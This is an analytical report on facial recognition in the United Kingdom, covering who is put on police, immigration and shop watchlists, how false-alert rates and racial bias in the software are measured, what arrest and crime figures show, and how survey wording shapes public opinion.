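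Under these limits, a European supermarket could use cameras to look for customers who seemed nervous, provided it complied with data protection law and didn't also analyse the cashiers. Lawmakers expressed doubt in the Act's preamble that the technology is reliable, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. That doubt applies equally to shoppers, but lawmakers limited the ban to work and education because employees and students are in a weak position to refuse.

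### Wanted suspects and missing people

Officers decide who goes on a police watchlist, following rules that each British force writes within national guidance. Watchlists can typically include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people whose bail conditions or court orders restrict where they can go, and missing people at risk of harm. The first national guidance, in 2022, also allowed forces to list some victims and possible witnesses. The Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in 2020 partly because the force's policy gave officers too much discretion over whom to list.

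Putting a missing person on a watchlist does not accuse them of anything, and the photograph may well come from their family. But some adults leave on purpose. A woman who has fled a violent husband may be on the list because he reported her missing. Her safety then depends on officers checking that she is well without telling him where she is.

Who is on a watchlist may also affect how criminals behave. The College of Policing's *Watchlist* tells forces to assess whether some people are especially vulnerable to exploitation and coercion by those trying to lower the risk of detection. For example, a gang that expected its adult members to be on the watchlist could send a 15-year-old instead.

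A custody photograph shows that someone was arrested, not that they were convicted. In 2012 the High Court found it unlawful for the Met to keep unconvicted people's pictures indefinitely. Since 2017, people without a conviction have been able to ask police to delete their pictures, but many don't know this. A picture nobody asks about can stay on file for years, although a watchlist that includes it may last only a day or two.

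### Registered sex offenders at Notting Hill

At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, police used facial recognition to check on people they already knew about. They stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching civil orders or the rules of the register, according to the Home Office.

People on the register have to keep the police informed of their address and travel plans, and some are also under court orders, for example to stay away from children. Going to a street festival is not an offence for most of them. An alert for a wanted man means the police have found someone they were looking for, but an alert here only gave officers a reason to stop someone and ask questions.

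There is a good case for such checks. The people listed have convictions, the law already requires them to accept supervision, and parents take children to the carnival. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* reports that the Met used live facial recognition to arrest 52 registered sex offenders for breaching their conditions in an earlier 12-month period. That total doesn't show how many offenders officers stopped who were following the rules. The carnival figures are more informative because they show about one arrest for every 12 people stopped.

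The checks also seem to go beyond the government's own proposals. Under the planned law, police would use facial recognition only when they believed that "wanted people could be present in an area", but most of the 86 were not wanted. Parliament could decide that convicted sex offenders should accept this kind of check, but it would have to write that into the law. Otherwise police could use the same reasoning to check anyone on bail or out of prison on licence.

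### People sought by immigration enforcement

Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to be in Britain, began with a short watchlist. Its *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, which applied from February 2026, limited the list to people with deportation orders, criminal charges or warrants against them, and allowed cameras only at specified ports. A trained, middle-ranking civil servant authorised each operation.

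The department tried the system at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Ireland. A three-day trial in November 2025 scanned 2,038 faces without a match. A second trial that month scanned 5,474 faces and produced two alerts and one arrest, according to The Detail's *Dublin passengers scanned with controversial tech by UK border force*. The department ran a third trial in February.

The policy of 8 October 2026 reaches much further. Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026) reported that people "liable to detention under immigration legislation" could be listed, as could those who have broken the conditions of their stay. This would include people who overstayed their visas. The documents describe this as a possible future use and do not confirm any operation against overstayers. Nobody under 18 may be listed, according to Carter (2026),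 in *Shabana Mahmood expands Uk Home Office Facial Recognition Immigration plan*.

The Home Office argues that finding people this way would disturb the public less than repeated visits to homes and workplaces. A raid on the wrong flat is worse for the people inside than a brief scan at a station, but the cameras would scan every passenger. The Holyhead trials also don't show how well the cameras would find overstayers, because the trials were set up to find other people.

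The wider policy also changes how people get on the list. A deportation order or a warrant requires a formal decision about a particular person, but someone might be listed as an overstayer because a database shows that her visa has expired, even if it was renewed and an official failed to record the renewal. The3million has warned about such errors. Computer Weekly asked the Home Office how it identifies and corrects them but got no reply, according to The Dispute Index.

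The photographs come from Home Office databases, and the February policy says passport-style pictures work best. For many migrants, that will be one they supplied with an application to live in Britain. Under the policy, officers had to delete the watchlist and all personal data from alerts within 24 hours. But the policy also says the pairs of pictures behind each alert "are retained" for later reviews of accuracy, which could easily take longer than a day.

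### Shop lists

Shops have the loosest standard for listing someone. Staff can add a person they suspect of theft without a charge, conviction or court order, usually using a still from the shop's own camera. Mercadona limited its list to people whom Spanish courts had banned, but few British shoplifters receive such a ban, so a British shop with the same rule would catch hardly anybody.

Retailers also keep their watchlists much longer than the police do, since shops open every day and police operations end. In the New Zealand supermarket trial, Foodstuffs North Island could keep offenders on its list for up to two years and their accomplices for three months. The company excluded children and vulnerable people from the list.

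A case in Manchester shows how a wrong watchlist entry can affect an innocent customer. In May and June 2025, staff at two Home Bargains shops told Danielle Horan to leave. She later learned that her face was on a Facewatch list because someone had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet paper. Her bank records confirmed that she had paid for it. The software had recognised her correctly, and the human check on the match would have confirmed her identity without revealing that the accusation was wrong.

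### Finding out about a listing and contesting it

British data protection law lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. Immigration Enforcement's *IE Facial Recognition Legal Mandate V 1.0* lists these subject access requests among the rules for its cameras. But the right is of limited use for police or immigration watchlists. The organisation normally has a month to answer, and should have deleted the list by then. It can also withhold information that would help someone avoid arrest. This is reasonable for a man wanted for murder, but it leaves an innocent person unable to find out whether she is on the list.

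Challenging the record behind the listing makes more sense. Someone with no conviction can ask the police to delete a custody photograph, and a migrant can ask the Home Office to correct her visa status. Registered sex offenders know they are on the register, and those with a lifelong duty to report can apply for a review, normally after 15 years. None of these routes is quick enough to stop an officer from approaching the person at the next operation.

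Shoppers should find it easier to challenge an entry, because a retailer's list lasts longer and the retailer has less reason to keep the entry secret from the person it describes. They can ask for a copy of their data, dispute the accusation and complain to the data protection regulator if the company refuses. But they first have to suspect that they are on a list, and the company may need a photograph to find their entry. Horan contacted Facewatch only after two shops had turned her away, and she had to prove that she had paid for her shopping before the company accepted that she should not have been listed.

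## Mistaken matches, unequal errors and arrests

Facewatch's software recognised Danielle Horan correctly, but the accusation against her was wrong. Software can also mistake a passer-by for someone else. Police describe such mistakes as extremely rare, while campaigners point to operations where a large share of the alerts were wrong. Both can be right about the same operation, because they divide the same number of mistakes by different totals.

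### One mistake, two percentages

Cambridgeshire Police first used live facial recognition in Peterborough in May and June 2026, in two six-hour operations. McMillan (2026) reports in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* that the cameras scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of 579 and 577 people. The system raised ten alerts, and officers confirmed nine as correct.

Suppose the tenth alert was wrong. The false alert rate, which is wrong alerts divided by all faces scanned, would be about one in 56,500, or 0.002 per cent, but one in ten alerts would be wrong. The first figure is a passer-by's chance of setting off a false alert. An officer responding to an alert needs the second, which is the chance that it flagged the wrong person.

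The tenth alert may not have been wrong. According to McMillan, police recorded no confirmed false alerts, so officers may simply have failed to establish who the person was. Local reporting supports the other figures. *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) gives the same rounded total, and *Facial Recognition Cameras Return to Peterborough City Centre* (Dublin, 2026) quotes an inspector who counted seven positive identifications on the first day. Ten alerts are too few to estimate the share of wrong alerts precisely, since one wrong alert in ten is consistent with a long-run share anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent.

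Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists confirmed and unconfirmed alerts separately. In five operations in Manchester city centre between 12 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, the cameras scanned 114,484 faces and raised 55 alerts. Officers confirmed 52 as true, and the force listed the other three as true but unconfirmed. It therefore reported a false alert rate of zero, though up to one alert in 18 could have been wrong.

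The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got a single alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Although every alert was wrong, one mistake in 330,000 faces is a very good false alert rate, and the operation's weakness was instead that it found nobody.

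### How the crowd, the list and the threshold change the result

The share of wrong alerts depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk past. The table below shows four imaginary operations, using error rates from Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), the National Physical Laboratory's test of the live software used by the Met and South Wales Police. At worst, the software wrongly matched one in 6,000 people with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000, as Computer Weekly reported. It recognised 89 per cent of the people on the list.

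| People passing | Faces on the list | Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 17 | 48% |
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 18 | 33 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 16% |

A bigger crowd always means more wrong alerts, but it raises the share of alerts that are wrong only if few of the extra people are on the list. Shortening the list cuts wrong alerts, but if police drop names at random, correct alerts fall at the same rate and the share stays the same. The share falls in the last row because police kept the people most likely to be in the area.

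Real operations have usually produced fewer false alerts than this. Manchester's watchlists held around 9,000 faces, so the worst-case rate would have produced about 17 false alerts, but the force recorded none. Official guidance allows for far more false alerts. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the College of Policing suggests a false alert rate of around one in 1,000 is acceptable. At that rate, the Croydon pilot would have produced about 470 false alerts, nearly three for every arrest.

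A stricter match threshold reduces wrong alerts further. When the National Physical Laboratory ran the Met's software against a list of 178,000 faces, it found eight false matches at thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62 and none at 0.64 or above, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. But a stricter threshold also makes the software miss more people who are on the list.

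Police cannot count the wanted people their cameras miss. Officers usually discover a false alert when they speak to the person, but they have no record of someone who should have triggered an alert and didn't. The British Transport Police therefore cannot tell whether their cameras missed people on the list or whether none of those people took a train. The laboratory could measure misses only because it used volunteers and knew whose pictures were on the list. On the street there are many more reasons for a miss. In Cambridgeshire's *BCH Equality Impact Assessment*, Hills lists old photographs, injuries, surgery, make-up, facial hair, religious head coverings and changes in appearance during gender transition.

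### Testing whether errors fall equally

Much of the concern about race goes back to *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Because the programs were classifying gender rather than matching faces, these figures cannot be used to estimate how often a police camera would confuse two people.

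The study prompted the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to look for similar gaps in face matching, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times as likely to confuse two people from some groups as two people from others. False matches were generally most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among eastern Europeans. Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. A few of the algorithms that searched databases showed no detectable gap in false matches. NIST has continued testing and has recorded improvements in later versions of some products, so results for one version don't reliably predict results for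 the next.

British police rely mainly on testing by the National Physical Laboratory. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a Cambridge research centre, noted that in the laboratory's 2023 test of the live software, errors did not differ significantly by race, age or gender at thresholds of 0.6 or above. At the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, the software wrongly matched significantly more Black people than Asian or white people.

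"Not significant" means only that chance could explain the differences. Eight false matches spread across several groups are too few to reveal a moderate bias, though they would reveal a very large one. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told a committee of MPs that the tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". Cambridgeshire's equality assessment nevertheless says the laboratory confirmed that the software shows no bias, and omits the threshold that finding depends on.

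Essex Police uses software from Corsight, a different company from the Met's supplier, but had said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above. Big Brother Watch pointed out that this number came from the test of the Met's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Each product scores likeness on its own scale, so the same number can mean a different degree of likeness in Corsight's software.

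The laboratory has since tested Corsight's software itself and found no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) reports that a separate Cambridge study found the system significantly better at recognising Black men than any other group. The laboratory had seen the same gap but did not consider it significant, and neither study found that the system falsely identified people disproportionately. The gap means that a wanted Black man would be more likely to be caught than a wanted white man, even if every alert were correct. Since resuming, Essex has reported 173 alerts and 57 arrests from 353,000 attempted matches, with no false matches.

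### The bias in the retrospective search

The clearest evidence of bias in British police facial recognition concerns recorded images. Forces search some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, using software that the German company Cognitec released in 2020. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested this software by searching for 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people.

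When a volunteer's photograph was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Problems arose when the photograph was not in the database and the software should have returned an empty list. The table shows how often it returned at least one wrong person instead.

| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
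| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false matches and the inequality in them, but the software then found only 83 per cent of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 99 per cent of the Asian men.

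The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does not give the threshold police were using, but it states that the operational setting found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps are large. Most of the test photographs were also sharp and well posed, unlike many security camera pictures, and the real database is about a hundred times bigger than the test one.

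A false match in such a search harms someone whose custody photograph looks like the unknown person in the picture and who may become a suspect. The wrongly matched person is usually of the same sex and ethnicity as the person police are looking for.

The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office between March and October 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, a record of ministers' written answers. The report did not come out until December 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the data protection regulator, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier. Two of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces wrote in a statement for their association, the APCC, that police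 had been using the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had already persuaded officials to reverse an increase in the match threshold, which was meant to reduce the bias, because it gave them fewer potential suspects. Raising the threshold always reduces the number of matches. Some of the lost suspects would have been the right people, but the table suggests that many would have been mistaken matches.

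The Home Office has bought replacement software from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test says the software was highly accurate at some settings, without significant differences between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over one range of thresholds, the software found everyone it should have and made no false matches in any group. The Home Office planned to try it in operational use in early 2026. The laboratory used much the same good-quality photographs as before, so the software could perform worse on blurred footage.

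### How much a human check can catch

The Home Office relies mainly on two human checks of every possible match to address the bias. Ministers explained in Parallel Parliament's *Police* that operators and investigators must also treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and follow other lines of enquiry before acting. The laboratory did not test whether these checks remove the bias. In December 2025 the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter.

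People are not very good at comparing strangers' faces, especially when software has picked out the faces because they look alike. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), the psychologist David White and colleagues asked people to find a match in lists of faces that such software had produced. Participants made mistakes more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better. Training can evidently help, but a check by an ordinary operator is a weak safeguard.

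Evidence unrelated to appearance is a stronger check on a facial recognition match. For example, phone records could show that the suspect was in another city. A witness who identifies the suspect from the same custody photograph that the software matched adds much less, because a likeness that misled the software may also mislead the witness.

Officers have only moments to decide whether to act on an alert. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, counted 42 alerts during the Met trials they observed. Officers rejected 16 of them as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. The officers' checks were useful, but nearly half of the 30 alerts that they rejected or found to be wrong still led to a stop.

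The software has improved greatly since then, but this may make the human check harder, because an officer who finds that nine alerts in ten are correct has good reason to trust the next one. The Met's human check did not prevent the mistaken stop of Shaun Thompson in 2024. The force says it has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert, whereas American police have wrongly arrested people after face searches.

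### Fair software and unfair burdens

Software with the same error rate for every group can still place a heavier burden on one group if police scan its members more often. If the false alert rate is one in 50,000 and police scan 500,000 faces in one district and 50,000 in another, they should expect ten false alerts in the first and one in the second. People in the first district also have their faces scanned more often.

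In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, the Green politician Garbett finds that the Met uses the technology disproportionately in areas with larger Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity populations, according to the London Assembly's summary. The Met can reply that it goes where crime is high, and that victims live in those areas too. It chose Croydon for its pilot as a crime hotspot, and 61 per cent of the offences that led to arrests in the pilot took place there. But police records partly reflect where officers have looked before, and cameras can add to that pattern by leading to more arrests in the same streets.

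The choice of whom to search for matters just as much in recorded images. Using a threshold of 0.7, the National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. White men made up about 69 per cent of the arrests it used but 29 per cent of the false matches. Asian men made up 7 per cent of the arrests and 27 per cent of the false matches. Black women made up 37 per cent of false matches when the laboratory searched equally for every group, but only 9 per cent when it followed arrest proportions, because police arrest relatively few of them. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

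### What the arrests and the fall in crime show

Supporters can weigh these burdens against many arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the Met's live cameras led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of which were of people involved in violence against women and girls. The six-month Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests from more than 470,000 passes by the cameras, or one for about every 2,700. One of those arrested was a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert, after which officers briefly stopped someone and let them go.

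Not every alert leads to an arrest, and not every arrest leads to a charge. Of the 52 confirmed alerts in Manchester, 14 ended in arrest, 25 had some other outcome and 13 led to no action. In Croydon, police had made 249 arrests with facial recognition since the start of 2024 and had charged or cautioned 193 of those people, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). Prosecutors may lack evidence against a guilty person or still be considering a case, so the website went too far in inferring that the cameras had failed to identify a criminal in the remaining cases.

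Arrest totals also mix serious and minor cases. *Facial recognition sting scans 34,000 faces in six hours* (Elworthy, 2026) reports that cameras scanned more than 34,000 faces on Peterborough's first day, and that both arrests were for missing court, one in a theft case and the other over shoplifting. The useful measure would be how many people police found who would otherwise have stayed free, or how much sooner they found them. Corsight, which sells the software, maintains that Essex could not have made the same 143 interventions with its older methods.

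The Metropolitan Police's boldest claim is that its Croydon pilot reduced crime. Recorded crime in the pilot area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, credited the pilot with a reduction in June, as the force prepared to put cameras in the West End.

The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the Met did not report what happened in a similar area without the cameras. If crime had fallen by 8 per cent there, facial recognition could explain at most 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall. Crime also tends to drop in a hotspot after an unusually bad year, whatever the police do. Each operation also brought extra officers to the high street, who may have deterred offenders. The larger fall in violence against women and girls is weaker evidence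 than it looks, because the Met singled out the category that had improved most.

Croydon already had facial recognition vans the year before, which also complicates the claim because the Met was comparing more scanning with less. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, or just over 2 per cent of the time. They might still have reduced crime if they removed a few prolific offenders. The Met could test this by checking how many offences those people had been committing.

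Researchers in the United States have made better comparisons. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues' *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared those whose police had adopted the technology with those that had not. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence. This is encouraging for supporters, but American police mostly search recorded images to solve crimes, so the finding may not apply to live cameras on a British high street. The lower rates may also partly reflect other improvements in policing that cities made at the same time.

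The Met promised to evaluate the Croydon pilot but had not released the full evaluation by June 2026, according to Statewatch. The Met could use the move to fixed cameras to run a proper experiment by choosing a group of similar hotspots, drawing lots to decide which get the cameras first, and sending the same number of officers to each.

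## What surveys in the United Kingdom find

Most people in Britain support police use of facial recognition, but most also worry about it. Ministers, campaigners and companies that sell the technology can therefore all quote accurate poll figures that seem to contradict one another.

The best national evidence comes from the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). In January 2025, researchers invited 9,676 members of a survey panel recruited through home addresses, and 3,920 people aged 16 or over in England and Wales completed the online questionnaire. The researchers chose whom to invite at random, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers. Random selection doesn't remove every bias, because about 60 per cent of those invited did not take part. After weighting, the sample was about as precise as a simple random sample of 2,706 people, with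 a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

### Support and acceptance in the Home Office survey

Overall, 64 per cent of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11 per cent opposed it. Most of the support was mild, with only 14 per cent strongly in favour. A quarter took neither side or didn't know.

The researchers then described four ways in which police use the technology and asked how acceptable each one was.

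| Police use | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching recorded images for a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| Live cameras looking for vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% | 4% |
| Live cameras looking for suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% | 4% |
| Searching for a face on an officer's phone | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% | 5% |

The Home Office's *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology* gives a headline figure of 88 per cent for acceptance of live cameras looking for suspects. This combines the answers "always", "usually" and "sometimes" acceptable. The questionnaire's only answer against was "never acceptable", so someone who would allow a camera van only during a hunt for a terrorist would count towards the 88 per cent. Without the "sometimes" answers, the figure is 59 per cent.

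Most of the 8 per cent who answered "never" accepted live cameras for at least one offence when the researchers listed specific offences. In this group, 54 per cent accepted the cameras for murder and 52 per cent for terrorism, while 30 per cent still rejected them for every offence.

People were least willing to accept face searches on an officer's phone, although these do not scan a crowd. One reason may be fear of misuse. Revealing Reality's *ICO Biometrics Report*, based on group discussions for the data protection regulator, found that some participants worried about "bad apples" in the police misusing the app. They objected to giving one officer so much discretion, rather than to the technology itself.

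### Where people would accept live cameras

Respondents also ticked the places where they would accept a police van with live facial recognition. Airports came first, at 81 per cent, followed by riots at 79 per cent and train and bus stations at 70 per cent. Shopping centres and high streets, where British police often use the vans, got 61 per cent. Acceptance was much lower for hospitals (44 per cent), schools and the areas around places of worship (both 38 per cent), and residential streets (37 per cent).

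The 63 per cent who didn't tick residential streets don't necessarily all oppose cameras there. Some may have ticked only the places that came to mind as sensible.

Sixty-four per cent of respondents accepted facial recognition at protests, slightly more than on high streets, although judges and campaigners treat protests as one of the most sensitive places to scan. The survey listed riots separately, so respondents were not thinking only of violent disorder. People with degrees and those who identified as lesbian, gay, bisexual or another minority orientation were less likely to accept the cameras at protests.

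The level of crime affected acceptance more than most changes of place did. Among respondents, 79 per cent thought live cameras always or usually acceptable in areas with high crime, compared with 36 per cent for areas with low crime. This supports the Met's decision to concentrate on hotspots, but it doesn't show that people who live in hotspots agree, because the researchers asked everyone.

### Worries, trust and differences between groups

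Given a list of possible concerns, 68 per cent of people chose the risk that someone could misuse or hack the technology. This option combines two fears, since a person who trusts the police completely may still worry about hackers. False identification came next, at 49 per cent, and 46 per cent chose a lack of control over the data police can collect from them. Only 20 per cent chose bias, and 19 per cent chose unreliable or inaccurate technology. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 49 per cent who feared false identification, unless many people think the software is generally accurate but its rare mistakes are serious.

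The survey took place eleven months before the government published evidence of racial bias in the software police use to search recorded images. People might answer the question about bias differently now.

White people and people aged 55 and over were more likely than others to support police use. Men, people aged 16 to 34, Black people, graduates and people in the survey's sexual minority group were more likely to oppose it. The Home Office warned that other differences between these groups might explain the results better than age or ethnicity.

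Support also rose with trust in the police. Support was 81 per cent among people who trusted the police completely, 72 per cent among those who trusted them somewhat, 46 per cent among those with little trust and 30 per cent among those with none. Even in the last group, only 39 per cent were opposed. These figures do not show that trust causes support.

### Staying away from scanned streets

The Home Office survey also asked people what they would do if they knew police were using live facial recognition in a particular public area. Sixty-seven per cent said it would not change their behaviour. Another 17 per cent said they would consider avoiding the area or would spend less time there, and 4 per cent would avoid it completely, while 8 per cent would be more willing to go.

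Ethnic minority respondents were more likely to say they would avoid the area or consider doing so. If police scan most often in districts with larger Black and Asian populations, as Garbett found in London, the people most inclined to stay away would also encounter the cameras most often.

The question was hypothetical for most people, since only 11 per cent of those who had heard of police facial recognition had seen or heard of it in their own area. The answers are therefore a better guide to unease than to how many people would stay away. But if even the 4 per cent did, a high street with 100,000 regular visitors would lose 4,000 of them.

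### Comparing 2019 with 2025

In 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned the first large British survey on facial recognition, in which YouGov questioned 4,109 adults. Seventy per cent thought police should be able to use the technology in criminal investigations, assuming appropriate safeguards, and 55 per cent wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances. People on a scanned street still cannot consent or opt out, but 46 per cent of respondents thought they should be able to, while 28 per cent disagreed. Among ethnic minority respondents, 56 per cent wanted that choice.

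Support was much lower for tracking in shops. Only 7 per cent thought supermarkets should use facial recognition to track shoppers' behaviour, and 77 per cent were uncomfortable with shops tracking customers. These figures don't measure opinion on watchlists for shoplifters, which serve a different purpose.

The figures of 70 per cent in 2019 and 64 per cent in 2025 do not show that support has fallen, because the questions were different. The earlier one was about criminal investigations, while the later one was about policing in general and included a neutral option.

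Revealing Reality surveyed 3,216 people across the United Kingdom for the regulator in February 2025 and found 63 per cent comfortable with police use of facial recognition and 18 per cent uncomfortable. The Ada Lovelace survey had put comfort at 67 per cent in 2019, but it used a scale from 1 to 10 and counted every answer from 5 upwards as comfortable, although 5 is just below the middle of that scale. The 2025 survey used a seven-point scale labelled from very uncomfortable to very comfortable. The 2019 question also mentioned a police database of 19.6 million photographs and was specifically about searching footage from crime scenes.

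A poll published a month after the Ada Lovelace survey seemed to show the opposite. The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce found that almost two in three Britons opposed police using artificial intelligence, such as facial recognition, to identify suspects, according to The Star's *Britons say they oppose police use of facial recognition tech* (2019). Opinion is very unlikely to have reversed in a month. One likely explanation for the difference is that the second poll presented the technology as AI.

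### How the question changes the answer

A poll of more than a thousand Londoners shows how much difference the term "AI" may make. In June 2026, Public First's *Polling Headlines* (2026) found 33 per cent in favour of the police using AI "generally" and 40 per cent against. But at least 60 per cent supported almost every specific purpose on the pollster's list, with exceptions that included predicting which individuals would offend and replacing staff. Describing a purpose gives people a reason for using the tool that they would otherwise have to imagine.

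In the Home Office survey, acceptance of face searches on an officer's phone also rose when people moved from a general description to particular cases. Half called the practice always or usually acceptable when they read the general description, and acceptance was higher in all ten cases that the Home Office reported. It reached 73 per cent for someone who posed a risk of harm, and was 57 per cent even for someone who simply refused to give their details.

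The form of the question also affects the answers. About 20 per cent of the Home Office's respondents ticked bias on a list of worries. In Revealing Reality's survey a month later, 49 per cent agreed with a statement that the technology works less well for certain groups and may lead to false matches. Agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing it from a long list, and a person can believe that software is biased without worrying about it.

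Answers about safety show a similar gap. Only 23 per cent of the Home Office's respondents ticked "it makes me personally feel safer" on a list of benefits. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* reports that, when asked directly, 54 per cent of people said camera vans on their local high street would make them feel safer and 13 per cent said less safe.

In the Home Office survey, about 94 per cent of respondents chose at least one benefit of facial recognition and about 89 per cent chose at least one concern, so the results could be reported as showing either widespread approval or widespread worry. According to the Home Office, a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that 91 per cent of people thought facial recognition beneficial for policing. It is much easier to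 see a benefit in the technology than to support it, which helps to explain why that figure is so high.

### What people know before they answer

Many people who answer these surveys know little about the subject. Half of the Home Office's respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about facial recognition, but only a quarter had heard that much about its use by police. A third had never heard of officers using their phones to search for faces.

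Participants in Revealing Reality's discussion groups had picked up ideas about biometrics from James Bond films and *Silent Witness*, a television drama about forensic scientists. In Revealing Reality's survey, 49 per cent agreed that facial recognition was accurate, while 36 per cent were neutral. Forty-eight per cent thought the current rules were appropriate and 38 per cent were neutral, probably because many did not know what the rules were.

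King's College London and Liberty surveyed more than 2,000 adults in June 2025 for *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, and found significant gaps in people's awareness of how little regulation there was.

Knowing more about the technology doesn't necessarily turn people against it. In the Home Office survey, people over 55 were among the best informed and also among the most supportive. Black respondents and graduates were also well informed but were more likely than others to be opposed. In Revealing Reality's survey, comfort with face searches on officers' phones rose when people learned the legal grounds for using them.

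### Polls paid for by companies, newspapers and campaigners

Face Int, a company that sells facial verification, paid the pollster Opinium to survey 2,000 British adults. In May, *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught* (McDonald, 2026) reported that 57 per cent of respondents saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state, 69 per cent thought the public should have a say in how it is used, and 54 per cent agreed that people who had committed no crime should not worry.

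The headline may have made the finding sound more personal than it was. Ethical Marketing News' *Britons want a say on facial recognition* reports that the 61 per cent worried that errors could wrongly implicate "individuals", not necessarily themselves. The same poll found that 39 per cent saw a risk of racial bias.

In June, Face Int released more favourable findings, again from 2,000 adults. Tarre (2026), in *UK poll finds strong support for facial recognition*, reported 81 per cent support for facial recognition at borders and 73 per cent for its use by police and security forces, with weaker support in shops and schools. Read separately, the May and June reports give opposite impressions of whether the public is alarmed or content.

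Face Int, the sponsor, describes itself as "privacy-first", so it could gain from worry about other companies' systems as well as from general acceptance of facial recognition.

Campaigners also read the Opinium poll selectively. In *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026), Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that "the vast majority of people oppose being treated like guinea pigs". In the London results, 72 per cent wanted a say and two-thirds worried about innocent people being arrested, but 70 per cent supported some police use, and more than half wanted it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards.

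Liberty's own poll is open to a similar objection. *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026) reported in July that the public was divided and that more than four in ten wanted police to use facial recognition only once laws were in place. Liberty presented a halt as something "the public also wants". That share is large, but Liberty did not claim it was a majority.

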